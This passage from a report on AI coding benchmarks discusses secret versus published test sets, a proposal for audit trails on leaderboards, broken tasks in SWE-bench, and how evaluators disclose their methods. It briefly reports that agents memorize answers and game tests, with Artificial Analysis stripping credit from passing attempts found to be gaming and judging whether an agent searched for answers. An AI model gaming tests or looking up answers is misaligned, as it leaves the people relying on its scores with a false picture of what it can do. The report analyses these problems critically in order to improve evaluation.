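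Keeping tests secret also reduces leaks, but it makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in the SWE-bench family because they could read the tasks, the tests and the submitted patches. The 132 FrontierCode tasks that have been in the Coding Agent Index since November are not public, so outsiders can't check them this way. If a test for one of these tasks requires a name that the instructions don't mention, users of the index must rely on Cognition or Artificial Analysis to notice.

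An evaluator can keep a set of tests secret while it is in use, then publish it with the saved submissions when a new set replaces it. Outsiders could then check the old scores, and leaks of the old tests would no longer matter. But outsiders would find faults months late, after people have acted on the scores. Letting an independent auditor read the current tests, or publishing a small sample of them, would help. For measuring progress over several years, replacing and publishing tests this way seems better than keeping one set permanently secret, so that nobody can check it, or permanently public, since agents can look up the answers.

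### Audit trails

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for anyone who publishes scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, asks for the following information to accompany each score:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- which interface details the tests require without saying so
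- what the evaluator did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

For Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, such a record could list Jain's 73.0% next to the 87.1%, along with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. With this context, a manager choosing a coding tool would interpret the 87.1% quite differently.

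Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI's change of mind about SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro. In both cases, OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can remove the tasks it considered broken and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra also points to footnotes in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, placed below the affected scores, which acknowledge that models have memorized some answers.

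The proposal would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on one of these, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or who had checked them. A company could publish the results of an audit without revealing the tasks. Readers would still have to trust the company, but they could hold it to a specific claim about how it reviewed the tasks more easily than to a percentage alone.

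Removing tasks can raise scores by itself, so evaluators who report a second score on cleaner tasks should also report how many tasks they removed and how older agents scored on the same subset. Uncertainty is also difficult to state in full, because evaluators can't measure the effect of a leak that nobody has found, the way METR could measure the effect of choosing a different curve.

By early December 2026, evaluators were publishing parts of such a record, mostly through practices that began before Ganhotra's article. METR releases the data behind both task suites, and Dan and colleagues counted their repairs to SWE-bench Pro by type. Once Artificial Analysis has reviewed every passing attempt, it reports the rate at which attempts passed and then lost their score for gaming. It also publishes the instructions for its Terminal-Bench judge, so outsiders can see what counts as gaming. Under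 those instructions, an agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its credit.
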